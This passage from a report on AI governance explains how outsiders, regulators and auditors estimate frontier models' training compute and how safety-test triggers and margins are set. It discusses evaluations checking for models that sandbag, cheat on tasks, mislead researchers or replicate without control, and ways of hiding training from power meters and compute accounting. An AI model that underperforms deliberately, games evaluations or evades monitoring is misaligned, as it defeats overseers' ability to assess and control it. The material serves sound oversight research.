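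An 11-fold range may be too pessimistic, because its ends assume that all four factors are at the same extreme. If each factor's range covers the true value 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the combined 90 percent range is about 3.4-fold, from roughly 1.7 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This narrower range is reasonable for studying trends. A rule that constrains the developer needs the wider range, because a developer that wants to appear to have used less compute can make several of the outsider's guesses wrong in the same direction.

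### Counting operations and comparing scores

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly if it knows enough about the model, because it then has no need to guess utilisation. For the usual kind of language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

where a token that the developer uses twice counts twice. The six consists of two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models use only part of their weights on each token, in which case only the active ones count. A model with 200 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can count the weights of an open model, so if its developer also reports the amount of text, the rest is arithmetic. For most closed models, both numbers are secret.

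Benchmark scores are the fallback when there is little other information. Epoch AI takes models with known compute, fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and uses it to estimate the compute typical of the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark results, because they already assume a relationship. A capability rule can have the same problem. If an auditor infers a model's compute from its scores and then uses that compute to predict its capabilities, the prediction contains no new information.

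The benchmark method will also overestimate the training compute of a developer with unusually good algorithms, because that developer needs less compute to get high scores. The estimate is closer to effective compute, meaning the number of operations the reference models would have needed to get the same scores. Epoch AI reduces this problem by choosing reference models of similar efficiency. For models from 2024, for example, it used only those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

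Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each defined by a 90 percent interval. The last column converts the error into time, using the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler reported.

| Label | Error in either direction | Typical case | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | Developer reported the details, or only utilisation is missing | 10 months |
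| Likely | 10-fold | Number format or similar detail is also missing | 20 months |
| Speculative | 31-fold | Running time and hardware are largely guesses | 2.5 years |

The label reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, number of weights and amount of data), so a compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. Still, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware.

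Comparing two models makes the error larger. If both estimates are in the best category and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 in either direction. When the estimated rise is fourfold, the true change could be anything from a small fall to a 19-fold rise. Outside estimates of this quality therefore can't show whether a developer has reached a fourfold increase that requires new tests.

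Whether the high or low end of a compute estimate is more cautious depends on how the estimate is used. To decide whether a test is overdue, a cautious auditor should assume that compute has grown a lot since the last test. When extrapolating from past progress, however, the auditor should assume that past growth was small, because overestimating it makes the next model look too safe.

### Compute outside the main training run

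These estimates all work best for pretraining. Developers also use compute in ways that are harder to count, and Epoch AI's operation-counting rule shows roughly how much.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task, and the developer may train on only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. The total depends on the number and length of the attempts, neither of which depends on the size of the pretraining text. An estimate based on chips and time will include this compute if the developer used the same chips during the period the estimate covers. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column of its database, so its main figure may leave out much of the compute used after pretraining.

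Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. Suppose a model with 1 trillion active weights generates 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a smaller model with 50 billion weights. Generating the text takes about 10^25 FLOP, while training the smaller model takes 1.5 × 10^24. An estimate that covers only the smaller model's training run would miss 87 percent of the total.

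This is also an example of distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Training the teacher may have taken far more compute than either step, and another company may have paid for it. Epoch AI's total includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds into the new one, but it excludes the teacher's because the teacher contributes only text. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than its training compute suggests, even if the figure is accurate.

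### Written assurances from the developer

A developer that won't publish its compute may be willing to answer questions about it in confidence. METR tried this in its three-week evaluation of GPT-5's reasoning version in 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document describing the tests before release, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to:

- make AI researchers more than ten times as fast;
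- seriously mislead researchers about its capabilities, or sabotage AI development;
- be capable of "rogue replication", which means obtaining the resources to keep running without human control.

METR also thought the conclusions would probably still hold after a further improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5.

OpenAI's one assurance about compute, as the card summarises it, was that the capabilities METR had measured were consistent with trends based on the growth of effective training compute. The company also said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no prompting methods or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. It also said it had no particular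 reason to think the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.

METR used the assurances mainly to rule out that its tests were misleading. It had measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 but seemingly still far too short for the dangers in question. However, it had not taken rigorous precautions against deliberate underperformance. METR believed that a model could fake the results undetected only after an unlikely jump in ability, and it discounted such a jump after reviewing OpenAI's information. The conclusion about misleading researchers therefore depended most directly on OpenAI's word. The other conclusions also depended on it, because they assumed that the measured time horizon was genuine. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the assurances made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

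The assurance about compute makes it less likely that GPT-5 surprised its own developer, but it gives no amount, so outsiders can't use it to calculate when the next test is due. The published summary also doesn't define effective training compute, so readers can't tell whether it includes reinforcement learning. METR withheld the exact wording of the checklist from its public report, although Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

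METR repeated the exercise that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It said it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true. Compute mattered more this time because METR also made a forecast, which assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. Even on an aggressive extrapolation, METR expected OpenAI's models to have a time horizon of no more than 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered anything below 20 hours to be low risk for the dangers it was studying. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the forecast's assumptions, so the public can't check whether the main one held.

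In the same report, METR decided to define future forecasts by inputs such as time or growth in compute. Its GPT-5 conclusion had covered improvements up to a certain size, which is circular, since nobody knows the size of an improvement until it has happened. A conclusion that holds "until training compute has grown fourfold" would be much easier to build into a rule, but someone would have to report the growth.

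By June 2026, METR was using information from the developer to reach its conclusions as well as for background. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

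Assurances would be more useful if evaluators asked better questions. They could ask how many times more compute this model used than the last one, separately for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and whether another model served as a teacher. Rounded answers would reveal little to competitors but would still give a much narrower range than Epoch AI's best category. The answers could be false, though, and an evaluator with access only to the model would have few ways to check them.

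### Confidential reports to regulators

A regulator can require developers to disclose their training compute and penalize false reports. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports that US Executive Order 14110 temporarily required developers to report their largest models, and Belfield noted in 2025 that the EU's AI Act required similar information. The Act's duty to notify begins at a compute threshold, so a developer has to track its training compute.

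Belfield proposes that companies report before a large training run begins. The report would include the expected compute in FLOP, the start and end dates, the cluster's location and total computing power, a description of the pretraining data and the expected capability level. Companies already have this information, so he thinks reporting it would be little burden. He takes more seriously the objection that dates and compute reveal release plans and costs to competitors. For sensitive items, he suggests publishing a limited version and giving the full one only to trusted bodies such as the home government.

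The separate items are useful because a regulator can check them against each other. Suppose a company reports 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 100 days. At full utilisation they would perform 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company also reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, the implied utilisation is 35 percent, which is normal. If it reports 5 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is 6 percent, and the regulator should ask what else the chips were doing. To avoid that question, the company would have to falsify several figures consistently, including some that outsiders can see.

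A report filed before training gives only the planned compute, and the company may later extend the run or add months of reinforcement learning. The regulator therefore needs a second report after training that lists the compute for each phase and for any teacher model separately. If the company reports honestly, the regulator will be no more uncertain about the total than the company is. But the reports cover only companies that the regulator can compel to report, and a developer normally can't see its competitors' filings.

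### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can compare its statements with its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a version of this in which auditors would have access to training processes, compute allocation records, governance documents and staff, with more access when the audit has to be more certain. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

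Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. The second uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor with today's methods could therefore find an error in a compute figure but still miss a training run that the company had deliberately kept out of the records.

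Some of this access already exists. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, and received non-public information such as how the companies used them internally. That is more than an evaluator gets from testing a finished product, but information about how a company uses its models does not show how much compute went into them.

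An evaluator who can see compute records during training could also report that a run has gone past its planned size while the company can still stop it. METR noted in its GPT-5 evaluation that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model, since theft and internal use are possible before release. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire automatically if they no longer hold. A limit on further training compute would be a natural condition for a capability test.

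Evaluators inside a company are best placed to notice reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, because all three leave traces in job records and data pipelines. But they can't see how much compute another company used to train a teacher model. Outsiders see only a summary of their findings, so they have to trust that the evaluators are independent.

### Checking the data centre

The remaining methods are meant to measure compute without relying on the company's word, mostly by observing the hardware. A power meter is the least intrusive option. In most large training runs, thousands of chips work on a batch of data together, exchange results and begin the next batch, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as its pace drifts. On simulated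 data, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a site declared to be serving users, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, provided the meter took at least two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding training, seven of which failed. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training experiments, an operator hiding its training also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. These results are promising, but the detection tests did not involve a real data centre, and the extra compute needed may be different for large models.

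The method detects training but does not measure how many FLOP it uses. It looks for the rhythm of synchronised training, so a site generating synthetic data or doing reinforcement learning might look as if it were serving customers, because the first is ordinary inference and so is much of the second. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives an upper limit on the hidden compute that a given record of power use would allow. It is unclear how tight such a limit can be, because most existing models of power use come from operators who were cooperating.

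Compute accounting tracks chip-hours instead. In the version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier checks the register and works out whether the chip-hours left over are enough for a forbidden training run. If the verifier can confirm 95 percent of a year's use of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the other 5 percent is about 44 million chip-hours, enough for 8 × 10^25 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation. That is nearly as much as the low estimate for the whole model in the earlier example, so even a register that is mostly verified can leave room for a large run.

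A verifier can check the register by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust with the company's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". The results are also hard to compare exactly because two runs of the same training program usually differ slightly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose developers set out to avoid this problem by releasing the weights, data, recipe and record of the pretraining computation in a form that others can verify. A company that keeps its data and methods secret could offer such a record only to a trusted verifier.

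Another way is to use tamper-evident network taps to record samples of the data entering and leaving each chip, then check the samples against the declared program. This could in principle reveal reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as pretraining. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that taps placed further from the chips, for example between servers, capture less and may be of limited value. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a lighter check, where an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns nothing about the job itself, so the company's secrets are safe, but a late answer is only a reason to investigate.

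All of these methods depend on the verifier knowing where the chips are. Spreading training over many sites makes that harder, and as algorithms improve, fewer unexplained chip-hours would be enough to train a dangerous model.

### Using several methods together

The table compares what each method can detect and how much uncertainty it leaves.

| Method | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Distillation | Range that remains |
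|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and running time | Included if on the same chips and dates | Missed if written elsewhere | Teacher's training missed | 3-fold to 11-fold from low to high in the example |
| Counting operations | Usually missed | Cost of writing it missed | Teacher's training missed | Up to 3-fold either way if the developer reports the details |
| Benchmark scores | Looks like extra compute | Looks like extra compute | Looks like extra compute | Depends on how similar the reference models are |
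| Written assurance | Only if the evaluator asks | Only if the evaluator asks | Only if the evaluator asks | No numerical range unless the answer contains a number |
| Report to a regulator | Only if the form requires it | Only if the form requires it | Only if the form requires it | The company's own uncertainty, if it is honest |
| Evaluator inside | Visible in records | Visible in records | Visible, but not the compute behind another company's teacher | The company's own uncertainty, unless it hides records |
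| Power meter | May look like inference | May look like inference | Student's training visible | Detects training but does not measure it |
| Compute accounting | Included in the total | Included in the total | Teacher missed if trained elsewhere | Whatever the unexplained chip-hours would allow |

Together, the methods can narrow the range far more than any outside estimate can. In the invented example, an outsider could place the model only between 9.3 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. If the developer then reports 1.5 × 10^26 to a regulator, and the accounts for its cluster leave room for at most another 8 × 10^25, the true figure must lie between 1.5 × 10^26 and 2.3 × 10^26, provided that the verified part of the accounts is correct and there is no second cluster. This shrinks the range from 11-fold to about 1.5-fold without requiring the verifier to take the reported figure on trust.

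A rule that refers to growth in compute can use a range of estimates. If only public estimates are available, the rule's author has to allow for an error of threefold or more in each direction. For distilled models, even an exact compute figure would be a poor guide to capability.

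## Setting the trigger level and the safety margin

A developer needs to set the trigger level far enough below the danger level that a model is unlikely to cross the gap before the next test. If the gap is wider than necessary, though, the developer will also stop scaling models that could safely have grown further. The right gap depends on how fast the test score rises with effective compute and how much effective compute can grow between tests.

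### Calculating the margin

Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous capability rises by s points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and effective compute may grow k-fold before the next test. The score can then rise by

safety margin = s × log₁₀(k)

and the trigger level is the danger level minus this margin.

In a hypothetical test, s is 10 and the danger level is 60. If effective compute can grow sixfold between tests, the margin is 10 × log₁₀ 6, or about 7.8 points, so the trigger level is 60 − 7.8 = 52.2.

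In practice nobody knows the maximum growth, so the rule's author must use a range. Suppose log₁₀ of the growth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 (fourfold growth) and a standard deviation of 0.3. In 95 percent of cases the logarithm will stay below 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 1.09, or about 12-fold growth, which gives a margin of 10.9 points.

If the test also has errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, independent of growth, they combine with the 3 points of uncertainty from growth (10 × 0.3) to give √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points. The margin becomes 6 + 1.645 × 4.24 = 13.0 points.

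| What the margin covers | Margin | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold growth | 7.8 | 52.2 |
| Uncertain growth, in 95% of cases | 10.9 | 49.1 |
| Uncertain growth and a test error of 3 points, in 95% of cases | 13.0 | 47.0 |

The 95 percent figure applies to a model that scores just below the trigger. A model that scores 42, five points lower, has about a 0.2 percent chance of passing the danger level before its next test.

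Test error lowers the trigger by only 2.1 points because random errors partly cancel, but a consistent error doesn't cancel. If weak elicitation makes every model look as though it had a third of its actual effective compute, the trigger has to drop by another 10 × log₁₀(3) = 4.8 points, to 42.2.

Even a random error of 3 points requires a large test. If a model would pass half of a set of independent pass-or-fail tasks, its score has a standard error of 50 ÷ √n points, where n is the number of tasks. Getting that error down to 3 points takes about 280 tasks, and with five tasks it is about 22 points.

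### When the straight line fails

The calculation holds only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the errors are normally distributed, and the author knows the slope. Wrong compute figures for past models would distort the estimated slope.

Scores that run from 0 to 100 usually follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. On the standard (logistic) curve, the slope at a score of 50 is 2.8 times the slope at 10. An author might measure a slope of 10 points per tenfold growth on early models that scored around 10. If the author assumed that slope stayed constant, they would set the trigger at 52.2 to keep a model below 60 through sixfold growth. But on the logistic curve, that growth would take a model from 52.2 to 72. The trigger would have to be about 39 to keep the model below 60.

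Capability can also jump. Suppose one interval in ten includes a new method that adds 10 points to ordinary growth. A model just below a trigger of 49.1 would then pass the danger level 14 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. Getting back to 5 percent takes a margin of about 16 points, which is the average growth plus the whole jump. If no such jump has happened yet, the author can't estimate its size from past data and has to choose an allowance by judgment.

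### How well compute predicts the finished model

A margin expressed in effective compute is useful only if compute predicts what a model can do after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on six public benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 of their own. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. A near-maximum like this is more useful for a safety rule than an average, because someone misusing a model can choose the best available post-training.

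They then fitted the curve to models from one period, typically three months long, and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That is a good result for forecasting but less reassuring for a safety rule, because if 96 percent of models stay below the curve, 4 percent exceed it, twice the intended share.

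Scores in difficult mathematics were less predictable, and newer models exceeded the old curve more often than intended. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the near-maximum score for a model with 13 billion weights. Over the period of their data, it rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge. Some of the rise may come from extra training compute, since models of the same size can train on different amounts of text. Still, a safety margin based on the early mathematics scores would have given little protection.

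Compute also improved the predictions only modestly. On the next period's models, the S-shaped curve's average penalty for prediction errors was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only within the range of compute that both periods covered, but a developer planning its largest run has to extrapolate beyond that range. The benchmarks also measure general skills, and dangerous skills may not follow the same pattern.

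The results support using compute to set a margin for about three months ahead when the test mainly measures knowledge. A test that depends on long reasoning needs a wider margin and a new curve for each generation of models. Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting the curve when too many new models exceed it, but by then those models already exist.

### Disputed rates of algorithmic progress

Heim and Koessler's figure of fourfold annual growth covers only training compute. Estimates of the additional annual gain from better algorithms vary widely. They include about threefold, sixfold with a range of 1 to 50, and 16-fold to 60-fold for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability another model already has.

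The table applies these figures to the invented test, with its slope of 10 and danger level of 60. It leaves out jumps and test error. The last column shows the trigger for a rule that requires a new test only after raw training compute has quadrupled, which takes a year at Heim and Koessler's rate.

| Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Trigger with a test every six months | Trigger with a test after fourfold raw compute |
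|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 4-fold | 57.0 | 54.0 |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 54.6 | 49.2 |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 53.1 | 46.2 |
| 16-fold (catch-up) | 64-fold | 51.0 | 41.9 |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 200-fold | 48.5 | 37.0 |
| 60-fold (catch-up) | 240-fold | 48.1 | 36.2 |

With a test every six months, the dispute moves the trigger by about nine points. If the rule counts only raw operations, the dispute moves the trigger by almost 18 points, because algorithms can improve for a whole year before another test is required.

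A developer that can measure effective compute avoids most of this problem. If it tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, growth adds at most 6.0 points between tests, whichever estimate is right. The estimates then affect only how often it has to test, which ranges from about every seven months with a threefold annual gain to every three months with a 60-fold gain. A regulator that can see only raw operations must either set a much lower trigger or require tests at much shorter calendar intervals.

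Catch-up figures are most relevant to developers behind the frontier, who can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. The figures are probably too high for a leading developer that has to invent its methods. The gain also differs between skills, as the mathematics and knowledge scores suggest, so anyone writing a rule should measure the gain on the rule's own test if possible.

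### Intervals and buffers in company frameworks

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. If a run at constant speed reached the fourfold mark on day 60, it would reach the end of the buffer on day 90, giving evaluators 30 days.

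On the invented test, the difference between fourfold and sixfold growth is 1.8 points. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, that margin would cover it only about 72 percent of the time, even if training stopped during the tests. If training continued, the 1.8 points would also have to cover any capability gained in that time. Anthropic expected that more dangerous levels might need a larger buffer or a test after every twofold increase.

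Shorter intervals between tests narrow the safety margin but require more tests. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, testing after every fourfold increase requires about 2.6 tests a year and a growth allowance of 6.0 points. Testing after every twofold increase requires about 5.1 tests a year and an allowance of 3.0 points. The number of tests a year multiplied by the allowance always equals the number of points a model gains in a year, about 15 here.

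To express the buffer as a test result, Anthropic planned tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a working imitation of Anthropic's own service to steal access keys. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the response. The threshold is cautious, because a model that succeeded on only 7 percent of attempts would be expected to pass about half the tasks. But Anthropic did not show how the threshold corresponded to a sixfold gap. It also listed only five tasks, as placeholders, so luck could easily have changed the result.

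In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Google planned early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass while still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, below the danger level. This buffer was the same size as the testing interval, so any allowance for test error or continued training had to come from designing the tests cautiously.

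Both companies treated compute and fine-tuning as separate conditions, so a model that improves in both ways at once can exceed the safety buffer before either condition requires a new test. Suppose effective compute from pretraining rises fivefold, and eleven weeks of fine-tuning has the same effect as doubling it again. Neither of Google's conditions requires a new test yet, but the model has improved as much as it would with tenfold effective compute. That is a gain of 10 points on the invented test, but a sixfold buffer covers only 7.8. A better rule would combine the two gains before deciding whether a test is due.

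Later versions rely more on judgment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the fourfold interval but doubled the allowance for fine-tuning to six months. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, has main sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, and covers the reports' timing and external review.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with an exception for some low-risk releases. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it is materially more capable and the change could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The rules for these assessments don't specify a compute multiple or calendar interval. Google sets "alert thresholds" intended to flag that a model may reach the danger level before its next assessment,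 and may test more often or move the thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

An adjustable buffer is useful when estimates of progress differ as much as those in the table. But an outsider who knew exactly how much compute a Google model had used still couldn't tell whether a test was overdue.

### Limiting growth model by model

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, begins with inexpensive tests. A developer can use the lighter rules as long as its models score below fixed limits on general benchmarks and on benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4 percent, OpenAI's o1 33 percent and GPT-4o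 20 percent. The developer should set its limits well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models.

The developer should also use its own results to forecast how much training compute would take a model past those limits, and discuss the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model passes any of the limits, the developer has to run a full capability evaluation and repeat it after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

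The template also requires a "pre-scaleup safety case", a written argument for how much further the developer can safely scale its model. An outside organization has to approve it, and the developer must stop at the approved limit. This turns the margin formula around. With a known score, the permitted growth is

permitted growth = 10^((danger level − score − allowance for test error) ÷ s)

With 4.9 points allowed for error on the invented test, a model that scores 45 could grow about tenfold, while one that scores 52 could only double. The fourfold and six-month rules would still require retesting the first model along the way.

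This wastes less room for growth than a fixed trigger, because a weak model can grow further and a strong one has to stop sooner. It also makes the reviewer more dependent on the compute figures, so a developer that underreports its growth can exceed the approved limit while appearing to stay within it.

### Early warning from precursor capabilities

An author who can't predict the size of a jump can test for skills that a model must have before it becomes dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these "but for" skills, because a model could not perform the dangerous action without them. For example, if building a weapon requires correcting failed laboratory procedures, a model that can't help with this lacks a necessary skill. METR's template similarly involves finding prerequisite tasks that a model can't do even after a serious effort to make it succeed.

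Testing each step of a dangerous project can give more warning than testing the whole project. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, and the model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it will complete the project in only 11 percent of attempts, but at 95 percent per step it will complete it in 60 percent. A test of the whole project would show little until shortly before the model became dangerous, while tests of the steps would show high reliability much earlier. The evaluator also has to recognize that the last 15 percentage points of reliability on each step matter far more than the first 15.

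*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing companies' vague and differing capability thresholds with a shared list of precursors. People may find it easier to agree on whether a model can do a specific task than on whether it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's framework. Each company would decide which precursors were serious enough to require safeguards and commit to those safeguards in advance. Apollo Research also wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes as soon as they find a precursor, before they release the model.

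Pistillo acknowledges that researchers may not understand capabilities well enough to list the precursors accurately, and may not agree on a list. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, while effective compute may grow more than tenfold in one year. He suggests that an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum start with the precursors experts already agree on, and that standardization come later.

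The more basic risk is that a supposed precursor isn't necessary for the dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, warns that a model may fail at devising new biological threats and still help someone build a weapon in another way. An attacker can also combine a model that has good ideas with another that can carry them out, even if each fails part of the test. Finding a precursor shows that a model is closer to danger, but not whether its effective compute can grow tenfold or only twofold before it gets there.

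### When to test

Testing uses up part of the margin if training continues in the meantime. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons on automated benchmarks take days, while tests of specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn up something unexpected. At 35-fold growth a year, two weeks of growth is a factor of only 1.15, or 0.6 points on the invented test.

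Building safeguards takes up much more of the safety margin. If better security takes six months and the developer keeps scaling in the meantime, effective compute grows almost sixfold and the model gains another 7.7 points. A developer that promises to pause can therefore set a higher trigger than one that promises only to start work on safeguards.

The Forum suggests testing earlier for some dangers than for others. Amateurs usually need access to a released model to misuse it, so developers can test for that risk close to release. A model that acts on its own, deceives its evaluators or would be valuable to a sophisticated thief can already be dangerous during development. Larger capability gains also call for earlier and more thorough tests, and the Forum notes that developers who scale in small, planned steps face fewer surprises.

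Between full tests, developers can monitor perplexity and benchmark scores during training. A sharp departure from the usual pattern is a reason to investigate immediately. An unexpectedly low score may also need investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

The Forum also recommends either leaving room for better elicitation or giving each result an expiry date. An expiry date works only if the developer can still restrict the model when a later test goes badly. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so its margin has to cover all the expected improvement from the start.

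### False alarms and late ones

The margin also depends on how much worse it is to stop too late than too early. Let F be the cost of stopping when the model would have stayed below the danger level until the next test, and L the cost of continuing when it would not. Stopping is better if the probability of passing the danger level is greater than

F ÷ (F + L)

The 5 percent risk in the example is right if a late alarm does 19 times as much harm as a false one. If it does 1,000 times as much, the acceptable risk is about 0.1 percent, the margin is 19.1 points and the trigger falls to 40.9. This result depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, where one unexpected jump matters more than all the ordinary variation. For a catastrophic danger, the author should treat 40.9 as the highest defensible trigger.

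False alarms will be common under any cautious rule. In the example, a model that scores exactly 47.0 has a 95 percent chance of staying below the danger level until the next test. If the developer stops every model at that score, 19 out of 20 stops will look unnecessary afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous capability has worse consequences than an extra test. This is easy to accept when a false alarm takes two weeks of evaluators' time, but harder when the developer has to leave a large cluster idle while competitors continue. A rule can limit the disruption from false alarms by using two triggers, a low one that requires a more thorough test and a higher one that stops training. The thorough test has to finish before the model can reach the second trigger.

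Company rules differ on when a false alarm justifies raising the trigger. Under its current framework, Google may update an alert threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the danger level. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter. The company had to pause training while it investigated, and could replace the test as too cautious only if the actual buffer was more than sixfold and the model was not close to the next level of risk. It also had to update the published policy before it resumed training. A stop within the intended buffer therefore did not allow Anthropic to move the trigger, even if it later turned out that the model could have been scaled further.

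## Testing the rule with inputs outside the assumed range

A safety margin covers only the range of values that the rule's author allowed for. When a hidden input lies outside that range, the formulas still give a forecast and a trigger level, and nothing in the numbers reveals the mistake. But the author can work out beforehand how wrong an input would have to be to reverse the decision. This takes some arithmetic and no confidential information:

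1. Write down each hidden input that the decision depends on, with its assumed range.
2. Recalculate the decision with values well below and well above that range.
3. Find the break-even value, at which the correct decision changes.
4. Publish the break-even value with the rule, so that anyone who later learns the true figure can tell whether the decision still holds.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's last two models scored 40 and 50 on a test of dangerous capability, and the danger level is 60. The next training run will use 20 times as much compute as the last one. Under the rule, the developer may begin the run only if the finished model is forecast to score below 60. The example leaves out the allowance for test error to keep the arithmetic short.

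The hidden input is how much training compute grew between the two existing models. The rule's author believes that it grew about 100-fold and sets the assumed range at 50-fold to 200-fold. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

forecast = latest score + last gain × log(next growth) ÷ log(last growth)

If compute grew 100-fold in the last step, the forecast is 50 + 10 × 1.30 ÷ 2 = 56.5, so the developer may continue. The two ends of the assumed range give 57.7 and 55.7, so uncertainty within that range doesn't change the decision. But if compute grew only fivefold, which is outside that range, each tenfold increase is worth 14.3 points instead of 5, and the forecast is 68.6.

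| Growth in compute in the last step | Points per tenfold increase | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 14.3 | 68.6 | Stop |
| 10-fold | 10.0 | 63.0 | Stop |
| 20-fold | 7.7 | 60.0 | Break-even |
| 50-fold (low end of assumed range) | 5.9 | 57.7 | Continue |
| 100-fold (assumed) | 5.0 | 56.5 | Continue |
| 200-fold (high end of assumed range) | 4.3 | 55.7 | Continue |
| 1,000-fold | 3.3 | 54.3 | Continue |

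The break-even value comes from setting the forecast equal to the danger level:

break-even growth = next growth ^ (last gain ÷ points left before the danger level)

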